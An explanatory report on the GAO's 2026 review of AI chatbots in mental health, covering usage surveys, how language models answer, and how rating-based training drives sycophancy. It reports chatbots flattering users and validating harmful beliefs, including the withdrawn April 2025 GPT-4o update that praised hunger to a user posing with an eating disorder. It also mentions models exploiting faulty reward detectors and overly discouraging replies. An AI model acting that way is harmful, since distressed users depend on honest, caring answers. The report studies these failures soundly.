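# The US Government Accountability Office's 2026 report on AI chatbots and mental health, and the evidence for its warnings

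## What the GAO report says

On 20 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal programs and advises Congress, published *Science & Tech Spotlight: AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a short report numbered GAO-27-109184. The report covers people's use of AI chatbots, programs that simulate conversation, for advice or comfort about their mental health. GAO's main warning is that chatbots, even those designed for mental health, are no replacement for a qualified mental health provider.

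GAO's report highlights three takeaways. The first is that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has not authorized any AI chatbot to support mental health. The second is that the settings that control how agreeably a chatbot responds are critical, and that some guardrails (safeguards developers add to prevent or limit harm, such as a referral to a crisis line) may not be effective. The third is that the challenges include potential harm, unproven effectiveness and changing regulations.

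### What kind of document it is

Congress created GAO in 1921, and the agency is best known for its audits, which a committee requests or a law requires. GAO staff examine how a federal agency runs a program, following published auditing standards, and let the agency comment on a draft. Audits often end in recommendations, and GAO tracks which ones the agency has carried out. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), published two months before the chatbot report, is an example. It covers the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the national number for people in a mental health emergency, and its full title calls for the Department of Health and Human Services to strengthen its oversight and security controls. FedScoop's *HHS suicide, crisis lifeline needs cybersecurity improvements, watchdog finds* (2026) reported that the Lifeline had made progress but still needed better contingency plans and better identity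 and access controls.

GAO uses its Science & Tech Spotlight series to give members of Congress and their staff a quick account of a new technology, usually in about two pages. GAO staff draw on published research and specialists to write each one. Unlike an audit, a Spotlight does not involve inspecting an agency or making recommendations, and it normally ends with questions for lawmakers to consider. The chatbot report is a Spotlight, so it does not oblige the FDA or any company to do anything.

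A year before the GAO report, the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei testified at a House subcommittee hearing on the risks and benefits of chatbots (*Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D.*, 2025). In an August 2026 report, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for members of Congress, called the science on chatbots and mental health "complex".

So short a format leaves little room for sources, and it helps to notice whose word each statement rests on. In its account of the problem and the technology, GAO credits four cautions to "experts" whom it does not name:

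- general-purpose chatbots can be dangerous when people use them for mental health needs;
- some guardrails may be ineffective, and their development may lag behind the technology;
- developers' talk of therapeutic approaches can mislead users;
- the field needs more high-quality studies, and it is too early to consider substituting any chatbot for professional care.

Other statements rely on information from the companies about what they train their mental health chatbots on, what status the FDA has given the chatbots, and whether the companies have run trials. GAO makes the remaining statements without attributing them to anyone else, including that the FDA has authorized no such chatbots and that chatbots lack clinical judgment. Anyone can check the claim about authorization against the FDA's records. The experts' cautions are harder to check because a reader has to find the studies that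 might support them.

### Two kinds of chatbot

To show why the issue matters, GAO reports that almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 said in 2025 that they had turned to an AI chatbot for mental health advice. It then cites experts' caution that general-purpose chatbots are not designed for this. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) offers some reasons why people use them anyway. Loneliness has grown, and there are too few providers, especially in rural and under-resourced areas. The health care system also discourages providers from accepting insurance, which leaves many people without an option they can afford, while chatbots are cheap and easy to reach.

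The rest of the Spotlight is organized around the distinction between general-purpose and purpose-built chatbots. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer on a wide range of topics, while purpose-built chatbots are developed for one task. GAO's examples of such tasks, all narrower than a course of therapy, are education about mental health, instructions for breathing or therapeutic exercises, and support between visits to a counselor or therapist.

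Some products fit neither category well. A Congressional Research Service report describes companion chatbots as designed for entertainment and personal relationships, for emotional well-being, or for the care of older people. A companion that plays a friend or partner has a purpose, but that purpose may not be therapeutic. According to the same report, people also use general-purpose chatbots as companions, though nobody designed or marketed them for it. Findings about one kind of chatbot may not apply to another. For example, a successful trial of a program that teaches breathing exercises is weak evidence about a general-purpose chatbot in a long conversation about a divorce.

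### How a chatbot answers a distressed message

Modern chatbots of both kinds rely on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* calls the chatbot the "user-facing access point into large language models". A company can replace the model and keep the chatbot's name, so a two-year-old test of "ChatGPT" may describe a model that is no longer in service.

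Suppose someone types: "I haven't slept properly in days and I can't see the point of any of this."

The software first combines the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message, in that order, into one long text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company that users normally do not see. Some products also insert notes saved from previous conversations, or passages from web pages the software has just looked up. The software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model as numbers.

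The model then calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, how likely that token is to come next. After the message above, "I'm" might get a high probability and "Congratulations" one close to zero. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness among the likely ones, and adds it to the text. Then the model repeats the calculation on the slightly longer text. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred rounds of this. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on stand for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

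P(reply | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × P(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) × …

where "context" means all the text that the software assembled at the start. Apart from what the model absorbed in training, the context is all it has to work with. Any fact about this particular person has to be in there.

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. First, the developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous collection of text, and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Then the developer trains it further on sample conversations and on scores for its replies, which makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Much of a chatbot's patient, sympathetic manner comes from this second stage, as does some of its tendency to agree with people. Many recent models also write out intermediate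 reasoning before they answer. This often improves the answer, but the model still produces the reasoning and the answer one token at a time.

GAO says that general-purpose chatbots construct their responses from online information and training data, while purpose-built ones are trained on mental health data and therapeutic techniques, "according to developers". This could mean that a developer ran extra training on transcripts of therapy sessions, or that it took an existing general-purpose model and wrote clinical instructions into the system prompt. Either way, the chatbot generates its replies by the same kind of calculation. Some older mental health chatbots instead selected from replies that people had written in advance. Such programs cannot make up facts, but they also have no reply prepared when a user brings up something their writers did not foresee.

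### Why fluent text can be wrong

The first stage of training rewards the model for matching its training text, which contains errors as well as facts. When many sources agree, the likely continuation is usually also true. A chatbot will probably list the common symptoms of depression correctly, because thousands of pages give the same list. But the training text may contain very little about whether a certain antidepressant is safe at a certain dose alongside a rarely prescribed drug. The model can still produce a plausible sentence that names a drug and gives a number, and the number may be wrong. A confident tone doesn't show that the answer is correct, because the model copies that tone from medical reference works. Further training and web searches make such errors rarer but have not eliminated them.

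GAO writes that both types of chatbot can generate "confident-sounding responses based on patterns in language" that "may not be accurate or understand personal context". In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for primary care providers, Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) caution that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and be unable to judge its accuracy, quality or biases.

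Missing personal context is a separate problem that can make even a factually correct answer inappropriate. For example, "I've sorted everything out and I finally feel calm" is good news from most people, but from someone who talked about suicide last week, it may mean they have decided to attempt it. A clinician who remembered that conversation would ask about this. If the conversation is not in the model's context, it can respond only to the cheerful message, and is likely to offer warm congratulations. Even a full record of what someone has typed omits much that a clinician would notice in person, such as slurred speech or weight loss since the last visit. Users can supply missing facts themselves, but people in distress may not know which facts matter, and some will hide the important ones.

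GAO adds that neither type of chatbot has the clinical judgment of a mental health professional. The term usually covers several skills that researchers can test separately, including diagnosis, recognizing an acute crisis (immediate danger, such as suicidal intent or a psychotic episode), and knowing what to ask next. The last may be the hardest to assess with a written test.

### Agreeableness and its settings

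The chatbot trait that the Spotlight discusses most is sycophancy, the researchers' term for a tendency to be agreeable and flattering. According to GAO, chatbots reinforce the user's perspective when they could challenge it. This is an annoyance in most conversations, but it is more serious when the user believes that everyone at work is plotting against them or that their family would be better off without them.

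GAO writes that there is "no universal off switch". Users can change custom settings or word their prompts differently, for instance with a standing request that the chatbot point out weak reasoning. Companies have more options. They can rewrite the system prompt or change the reward signals (the scores from the second stage of training) so that pleasing the user raises a reply's score less. GAO also lists "context framing", presumably the way the surrounding text presents the conversation to the model, and other settings it doesn't specify. The user controls only help people who know about them and think to use them, and someone who is sure of a false belief has little reason to ask the chatbot to challenge it.

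### How mature the technology is

On the maturity of the technology, GAO first reports that as of November 2026 the FDA had not granted marketing authorization (permission to sell a medical device for a stated use) to any chatbot for mental health care. GAO then discusses the two kinds of chatbot separately.

People already use general-purpose chatbots widely for emotional and psychological support. Some developers added guardrails after such chatbots were, in GAO's word, "linked" to people who harmed themselves, which does not mean that a chatbot caused anyone's injury. The experts caution that some guardrails may not work now and that the people who develop them may not keep up with the models. The second concern would remain even if every current guardrail passed its tests, because a safeguard that works on one model may need fresh testing on the next.

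The concern with purpose-built chatbots is what developers tell the public. Some claim that their products draw on therapeutic approaches. Even if that is accurate, users may believe they are getting care comparable to a professional's, which GAO's experts caution against. Two companies, which GAO does not name, have advertised that their chatbots hold an FDA designation. It speeds up review for narrow and specific medical uses but does not guarantee later authorization. Some companies also report finished or ongoing randomized controlled trials, which assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, but GAO gives no results from them.

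### Opportunities and challenges

The first opportunity GAO lists is that chatbots may complement professionals. Its examples of purpose-built chatbots include support between therapy visits. A program that guides a patient through a breathing exercise a few days before the next appointment, for instance, adds to the therapist's work. GAO's main warning concerns people who use such a program without seeing a therapist.

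The challenges are the ones listed in the third takeaway. "Unproven effectiveness" means that nobody has yet shown well enough that chatbots help. They may help a good deal or not at all. "Potential for harm" doesn't indicate how often harm occurs or how bad it is.

GAO hedges most of its warnings, writing that guardrails "may" fail, that claims "can" mislead, and that "some" safeguards are in doubt. Such statements are easy to confirm and very hard to refute, because a single documented failure supports the claim that some guardrails may be ineffective, and no number of successful tests could rule out a failure. Readers would want to know how often the failures happen, with which models, and to whom. Different warnings call for different kinds of study.

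| GAO's warning | Evidence that could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots can be dangerous for mental health needs | Company data, health records and court filings about real users, ideally with a comparison group |
| Chatbots reinforce the user's perspective | Experiments that measure how often chatbots agree compared with people, and what the agreement does to users |
| Answers may be inaccurate, and chatbots lack clinical judgment | Vignettes, which are short written cases, put to both chatbots and clinicians |
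| Some guardrails may be ineffective | Conversations in which a tester or a second AI plays a person in an acute crisis |
| Developers' claims can mislead users | Surveys and experiments on what users believe they are getting |
| Effectiveness is unproven | Randomized controlled trials that measure symptoms, with follow-up |
| No chatbot replaces a qualified provider | Trials that compare a chatbot directly with professional care |
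| The FDA has authorized no chatbot for mental health care | The FDA's public records of its decisions |

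## Surveys of who uses chatbots for mental health

### The source of the one-in-five figure

GAO's figure for young Americans comes from a survey that RAND, a nonprofit research organization, ran in November 2025. McBain, Cantor and colleagues reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (JAMA Pediatrics, 2026) that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice. The researchers invited 1,727 members of a standing RAND panel, and 1,009 answered online in English. They weighted the answers to match the US population by age, sex, race and region, and estimated that about 8.2 million young people had used chatbots for this purpose.

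The questionnaire asked whether respondents had ever used an AI chatbot, giving ChatGPT, Gemini, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Meta AI as examples. It then asked those who said yes whether they had ever gone to one for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The researchers chose plain words so that 12-year-olds would understand the question, and they did not ask about diagnoses. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam counts as a user. The researchers also did not ask which chatbot people had used, so it is unknown how the 19.2% divides between general-purpose and purpose-built products.

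Use was higher among 18- to 21-year-olds (24.1%) and among females (25.0%). Of those who had used a chatbot this way, 42.8% did so at least monthly, including 5.8% who did so daily or almost daily, while the rest hardly ever did. This means about one in twelve of all young people used a chatbot this way at least monthly.

Young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely to have used a chatbot (27.7%), even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race and region. So people already in contact with the health system use chatbots too. More distressed people are probably more likely to try both. McBain and colleagues also note that the 19.2% is close to the 19.8% of young people who receive counseling, but caution that the two measures are not equivalent. Counseling is formal care, whereas a single message to a chatbot counts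 as use in their survey.

### Why an earlier survey gave 13%

The same team had asked people of the same ages a similar question in February and March 2025. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, a research letter in JAMA Network Open, reported that 13.1% of 1,058 respondents had used generative AI for mental health advice. RAND (2026), in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots*, announced that use had risen by more than 40% in a year, but the November survey came only eight or nine months after the earlier one.

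Chance alone probably does not explain the gap. If both surveys had been simple random samples, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them would be

1.96 × √(0.131 × 0.869 / 1,058 + 0.192 × 0.808 / 1,009) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percentage points, and the gap is 6 points. Weighting makes the true margin wider, especially for the early-2025 survey, in which only 147 respondents represented everyone aged 18 to 21.

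Differences in method explain some of the increase. In November the team added "stressed" to the list of feelings, asked about "AI chatbots" instead of "generative AI", and gave more examples, all of which make a yes more likely. The early-2025 survey also drew on a second panel, run by the polling company Ipsos, and its weighted sample was younger. Younger teenagers use chatbots less for this purpose, but the difference in age explains little of the increase. Applying the earlier age mix to the November answers lowers the figure only from 19.2% to about 18%.

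Most of the increase came from 12- to 17-year-olds. The share among 18- to 21-year-olds barely moved, from 22.2% to 24.1%, so the share among the younger group must have roughly doubled, from about 8% to about 16%, to produce the overall rise. Regular use did not grow: in early 2025, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, or 8.6% of all young people, compared with 8.2% in November. Many younger teenagers may have tried a chatbot once or twice during 2025, or the word "stressed" may have brought in people with minor worries who would have answered no to the earlier question. A survey could tell these explanations apart by asking each version of the question to a random half of its sample.

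### Surveys of adults

KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults by internet and telephone between 24 February and 2 March, in English and Spanish. It found that 16% had sought information or advice about their mental health from an AI tool in the past year. The share was 28% among adults under 30 and 8% among those 50 or older. It was also higher among uninsured adults (30%) than insured adults (14%), partly because younger adults are more likely to lack insurance.

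In KFF's poll, 42% of adults who had used AI for mental health said they later followed up with a mental health professional. This result is based on 234 people and has a margin of error of 8 percentage points. It doesn't show how many people went without care they needed, because some only wanted to know what a symptom meant and KFF did not measure how many needed treatment. The poll does show that people who use AI for their mental health often don't go on to see a professional, particularly if they are young. Of all adults under 30, 16% had used AI this way and not followed up with a professional.

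The Stanford policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, by William Agnew, Jared Moore and two colleagues, cites a higher estimate. Stanford researchers found that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults had used large language models "for mental health purposes". That phrase is broader than KFF's "information or advice", and the estimate has no time limit, whereas KFF asked about one year. The brief also cites a survey of people who reported having mental health problems, in which 49% had used chatbots for mental health and emotional support.

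The highest of the three estimates comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. It found that 35% used AI at least one day in a typical week to "discuss or deal with" mental health concerns. A weekly figure should be lower than KFF's yearly one, since every weekly user is also a yearly user. The sample is a likely reason that this one is higher. The researchers recruited from a commercial panel with an invitation that described the survey as being about seeking help for mental health, and 70% of participants had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers say that the results do not represent the country.

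Their survey is more useful for comparing people within the sample. Respondents with symptoms of depression or anxiety were more likely to use AI for support. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, who made up 5.5% of the sample. Nearly 60% of all respondents named family or friends among the people they would usually turn to. Of 511 respondents who used AI and had ever seen a professional, 28% said they had seen professionals less often since they started using it. AI may be displacing care, but therapy also ends for other reasons, and the survey had no comparison group to show how many people would have cut back anyway.

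### How the wording changes the estimate

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey published in November 2026. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. The advice could have been about anything, including which course to take, so the 68% is not an estimate of mental health use. The young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether loneliness led them to the chatbot or the chatbot kept them from other people. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship.

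Surveys that ask broadly about coping give the highest figures. In a survey for George Mason University in December 2025, 53.6% of 507 adults said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs (Open Minds, *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*). Someone who has a chatbot draft a difficult email could reasonably be counted in that figure.

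Surveys that ask about emotional support report much lower figures. The Pew Research Center found that 14% of US adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. Pew's figure for US teenagers was 12%, according to Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026). Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) counted social interactions instead, and found that 27% of adults who use the internet had them with chatbots.

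| Survey | People asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | US adults | Talking through mental health concerns as with a companion, past year | 9% |
| Pew, in Silberling | US teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | US, ages 12 to 21 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous, ever | 13% |
| Pew, in JCOTS | US adults | Companionship or emotional support | 14% |
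| KFF | US adults | Mental health information or advice, past year | 16% |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | US, ages 12 to 21 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, ever | 19% |
| Stanford | US adults | "Mental health purposes" | 24% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults online | Social interactions | 27% |
| Gallup, in Gault | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | AI as a companion | 33% |
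| Ueda and colleagues | US, ages 18 to 49, not representative | Discussing or dealing with mental health concerns, weekly | 35% |
| George Mason, in Open Minds | US adults | Managing stress, anxiety or other mental health needs | 54% |

None of these surveys asked how many people use a chatbot as a therapist. KFF's 9% is probably the closest estimate. When YouGov used the word "therapist" in a poll, many Americans said they would not be comfortable using AI in place of a professional one (*Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*).

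The surveys in the table differ in sample, age range and date as well as wording, so the table can't show how much of the spread comes from definitions. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates that effect by applying two definitions to the same 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, which a language model classified. The narrow definition required a real person to be explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 0.21% of conversations met it. The broad definition included any conversation that touched on mental health, such as a request for a school essay on depression, and 4.90% met it, 23 times as many. In a check against human reviewers, about a third of the conversations the model flagged were false alarms, but errors of that size do not account for a 23-fold difference.

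These figures are shares of conversations, while the surveys measure shares of people. Someone who asks a chatbot about recipes and spreadsheets every day and about a panic attack once a year counts as one person using chatbots for mental health in a survey, but adds almost nothing to the share of conversations about it. Companies' published counts are also hard to compare with the surveys, because they usually cover messages or users in a given week.

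### Why people turn to chatbots

In KFF's survey, the most common reason for using AI for physical or mental health was wanting quick information or support, which 65% of users called a major reason. Fewer cited cost (19%) or having no regular provider or available appointment (18%). However, 38% of users under 30 cited the lack of a provider or appointment, and 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 cited cost. *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (HealthDay, 2026) reported similar motives from a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not. Both surveys combine physical and mental health, so they may understate how much access matters to people looking for a therapist.

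Some people use chatbots as a stopgap while they wait for treatment. *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* (Bory, 2025) reports that over a third of the US population lives in an area with an official shortage of mental health workers, and that one in four adults with a mental illness reports unmet need for treatment. Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, 18% had a major depressive episode in the past year, and 40% of those received no mental health care, according to federal figures that McBain and colleagues cite in their early-2025 study.

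Even an expensive AI therapy app can cost much less than talk therapy without insurance. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* describes an app that charged $690 a year, while uninsured talk therapy can cost hundreds of dollars an hour. Tom Insel, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that most people who need care don't get it, and that 40% of those who do receive "minimally acceptable care". For many users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may therefore be no help at all, which is a different comparison from the one in GAO's main warning.

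Privacy is the other large motive. In KFF's poll, 36% of AI health users said a major reason they used AI was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 34% of adults use chatbots for health, and that more than half of them (18% of all adults) use them for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. One user, Vince Lahey of Arizona, told KFF Health News that a chatbot was "someone that I could share more secrets with than my therapist".

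Lahey's therapist may well not know about the chatbot, and so would have no chance to correct its advice. In RAND's November survey, 63% of the young users had told nobody about their use, and 16% had told a parent, teacher, physician or other trusted adult. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed first-year psychology students at a Belgian college. Of the students who used chatbots for their mental health, 42 were in treatment or had been, and 35 of those had not told their therapist. Some of the 35 may have finished treatment before they tried a chatbot.

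Chatbots give users privacy from the people around them, but the company that runs the chatbot still receives everything they say. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told KFF Health News that federal patient privacy protections do not cover AI therapy apps. People seem to accept this uneasily. In KFF's poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded some of their own medical information.

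### How helpful users say the advice was

Most surveyed users rated the chatbots' responses favorably. In the November survey, 91.7% of young users called the advice helpful, though more chose "somewhat helpful" (66.7%) than "very helpful" (25.0%). In KFF's poll, 85% of adults who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the responses, including 27% who were very satisfied.

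The general public is less positive about chatbots than their users are. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026). On stress, 29% thought chatbots do more to hurt the people who use them, and 22% thought they do more to help. The gap was wider on loneliness and depression, and about three in ten were unsure. Many of these people have never used a chatbot for these purposes, so their doubts are no better evidence than the users' approval. People who distrust chatbots are also unlikely to become users, which raises the users' ratings.

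McBain and colleagues also suggest caution because high ratings may reflect flattery more than good advice. Someone convinced that a friend has betrayed them will probably find it helpful to hear that they are right. Insel told KFF Health News that psychotherapy is mostly meant to make people face what they have been avoiding. People might therefore rate a good therapy session lower on the day than a bad conversation with a chatbot.

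User ratings also lack a comparison group. People tend to ask for help when they feel worst, and most bad moods lift on their own within hours or days. A user who feels better the next morning may credit the chatbot. Only a comparison group can show how many users would have felt better without it, so evidence on symptoms has to come from clinical trials.

The ratings are even weaker evidence about safety. The November questionnaire offered only three answers, "very helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful", so respondents harmed by the advice had no way to report it. Users may also not recognize harm, for example if a chatbot failed to mention that their symptoms called for urgent care. The people who were harmed most are also the least likely to answer surveys.

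A sample this small would miss rare events even with a better question. The November survey included 184 young people who had used a chatbot for mental health advice. If the researchers had asked all of them about serious harm and nobody had reported any, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.6%. This is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly 3/n when there are no cases among n people. Among 8.2 million users, a rate of 1.6% would mean about 130,000 young people seriously harmed.

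## Why chatbots agree with users

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies. Like the ratings in the surveys, these can favor agreement because people tend to like hearing that they are right. The way ratings shape a chatbot's behavior explains why, as GAO notes, there is no universal way to turn off agreeableness.

### From ratings to replies

Most developers use some version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a second program that gives each reply a score r, so that the scores reproduce people's choices as closely as possible. The usual formula is

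P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a larger gap means a more lopsided vote. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the result is

trained probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

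where ∝ means "proportional to" and β is the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the more the scores count.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone tells a chatbot their sister hasn't called for two weeks and must hate them. The chatbot can give one of two replies, identical except that one agrees and the other suggests the sister may be busy. If raters pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the odds of agreement after training are exp(0.405 / β) to 1.

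| β | Odds of agreeing after training | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With β = 0.1, a 60–40 split among raters becomes almost constant agreement, though two in five ratings went the other way.

The effect of training also depends on how often the original model agreed with users. If it agreed in only 1 of every 1,000 replies, the same training would raise that to about 5%. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that when the original model almost always gives the same answer, whatever the user believes, training on ratings barely changes how often it agrees. (Their β is the inverse of the quantity used here.) A chatbot should therefore be less likely to go along with a user who names the wrong capital of France than with one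 who says their sister hates them, and conversations about mental health are full of claims of the second kind.

Real replies differ in many ways, and raters also value accuracy, so the scores can favor correcting the user. To see how often they favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When a model wrote several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, writing more replies made it agree more often on those questions and less often on the rest. This kind of feedback therefore discourages sycophancy in most cases but encourages it in a large minority, at least on trivia.

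The strength of raters' preferences also matters, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs of replies to a message, but only 1% of the time in a tenth pair, where the agreement is plainly dangerous. The average reward gap is then (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10, or about −0.09, which favors correction. The result therefore depends on whether raters recognize a dangerous reply.

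A 2024 paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that sycophancy was "likely driven in part by human preference judgments" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to Shapira and colleagues, that research showed that raters prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. They suggest that such replies feel more supportive, or that the rater shares the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as when a chatbot user clicks a thumbs-up button.

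### The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' thumbs-up clicks contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article, describes how ChatGPT responded with affirmations praising hunger when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement.

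The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the formula, the company had changed r so that agreeing replies scored higher. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

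OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. Asking users what they like can't reveal sycophancy if they like it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published guidelines for model behavior already had a section against sycophancy.

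Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavior problems block a launch. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

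### What each setting can change

OpenAI could not simply switch off the agreeableness, because training on ratings slightly shifts the probabilities of all the model's replies and leaves no separate part to disable. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When people rated chatbots built to be high or low in sycophancy, the two groups of chatbots differed by 2.2 standard deviations on uncritical agreement but only about 0.5 on excitement. A setting that makes a chatbot sound less excited could therefore leave it just as likely to agree uncritically.

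A system prompt changes the text the model works from without changing the model. A new prompt can take effect within hours, as OpenAI's did, and the effect can be large. In an experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) added an instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user rose from 62% to 77%. An instruction to challenge people should have the opposite effect, but the model's trained tendency to agree remains, and companies that build their own products on the same model write their own prompts. The effect may also fade during a long conversation. Wei told the House subcommittee that chatbots can become increasingly inconsistent over prolonged conversations, which is when a distressed user may most need the instruction to work.

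Reward signals change the model itself. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from adding to the original model's sycophancy. In the example of the sister, λ = 0.405 would bring the odds back to even, but the original model's tendency to agree would remain. The method also needs a program that reliably detects endorsement, which is difficult because people often imply their beliefs without stating them. Training against a faulty detector teaches the model to exploit the detector's faults. In personal conversations, the company also has no way to identify which beliefs are false, since nobody there knows whether the sister is angry.

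Developers can also overcorrect for sycophancy, which may leave a user with depression no better off. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

The way a user frames a question gives a chatbot cues about which answer to favor. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tests of standard opening messages, the chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the option the user said they were leaning toward. Asking about a decision without revealing a preference removes that cue, but few people describe a family quarrel so neutrally. Earlier conversation is also a cue. In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic explains that a model treats the previous dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent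 with it, so a chatbot that has agreed with a user for an hour is harder to steer away from agreeing. OpenAI found that stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Settings that let users adjust a chatbot's behavior leave the decision to the people whose preferences helped make it sycophantic. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI pointed users to custom instructions and promised a choice of personalities. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, then picked one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one more often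 said that it gave the most objective advice.

However, people do not seem to want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. The two results are compatible because the standard chatbot was already sycophantic. Users may prefer roughly the amount of agreement that companies now provide.

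### How sycophantic chatbots are now

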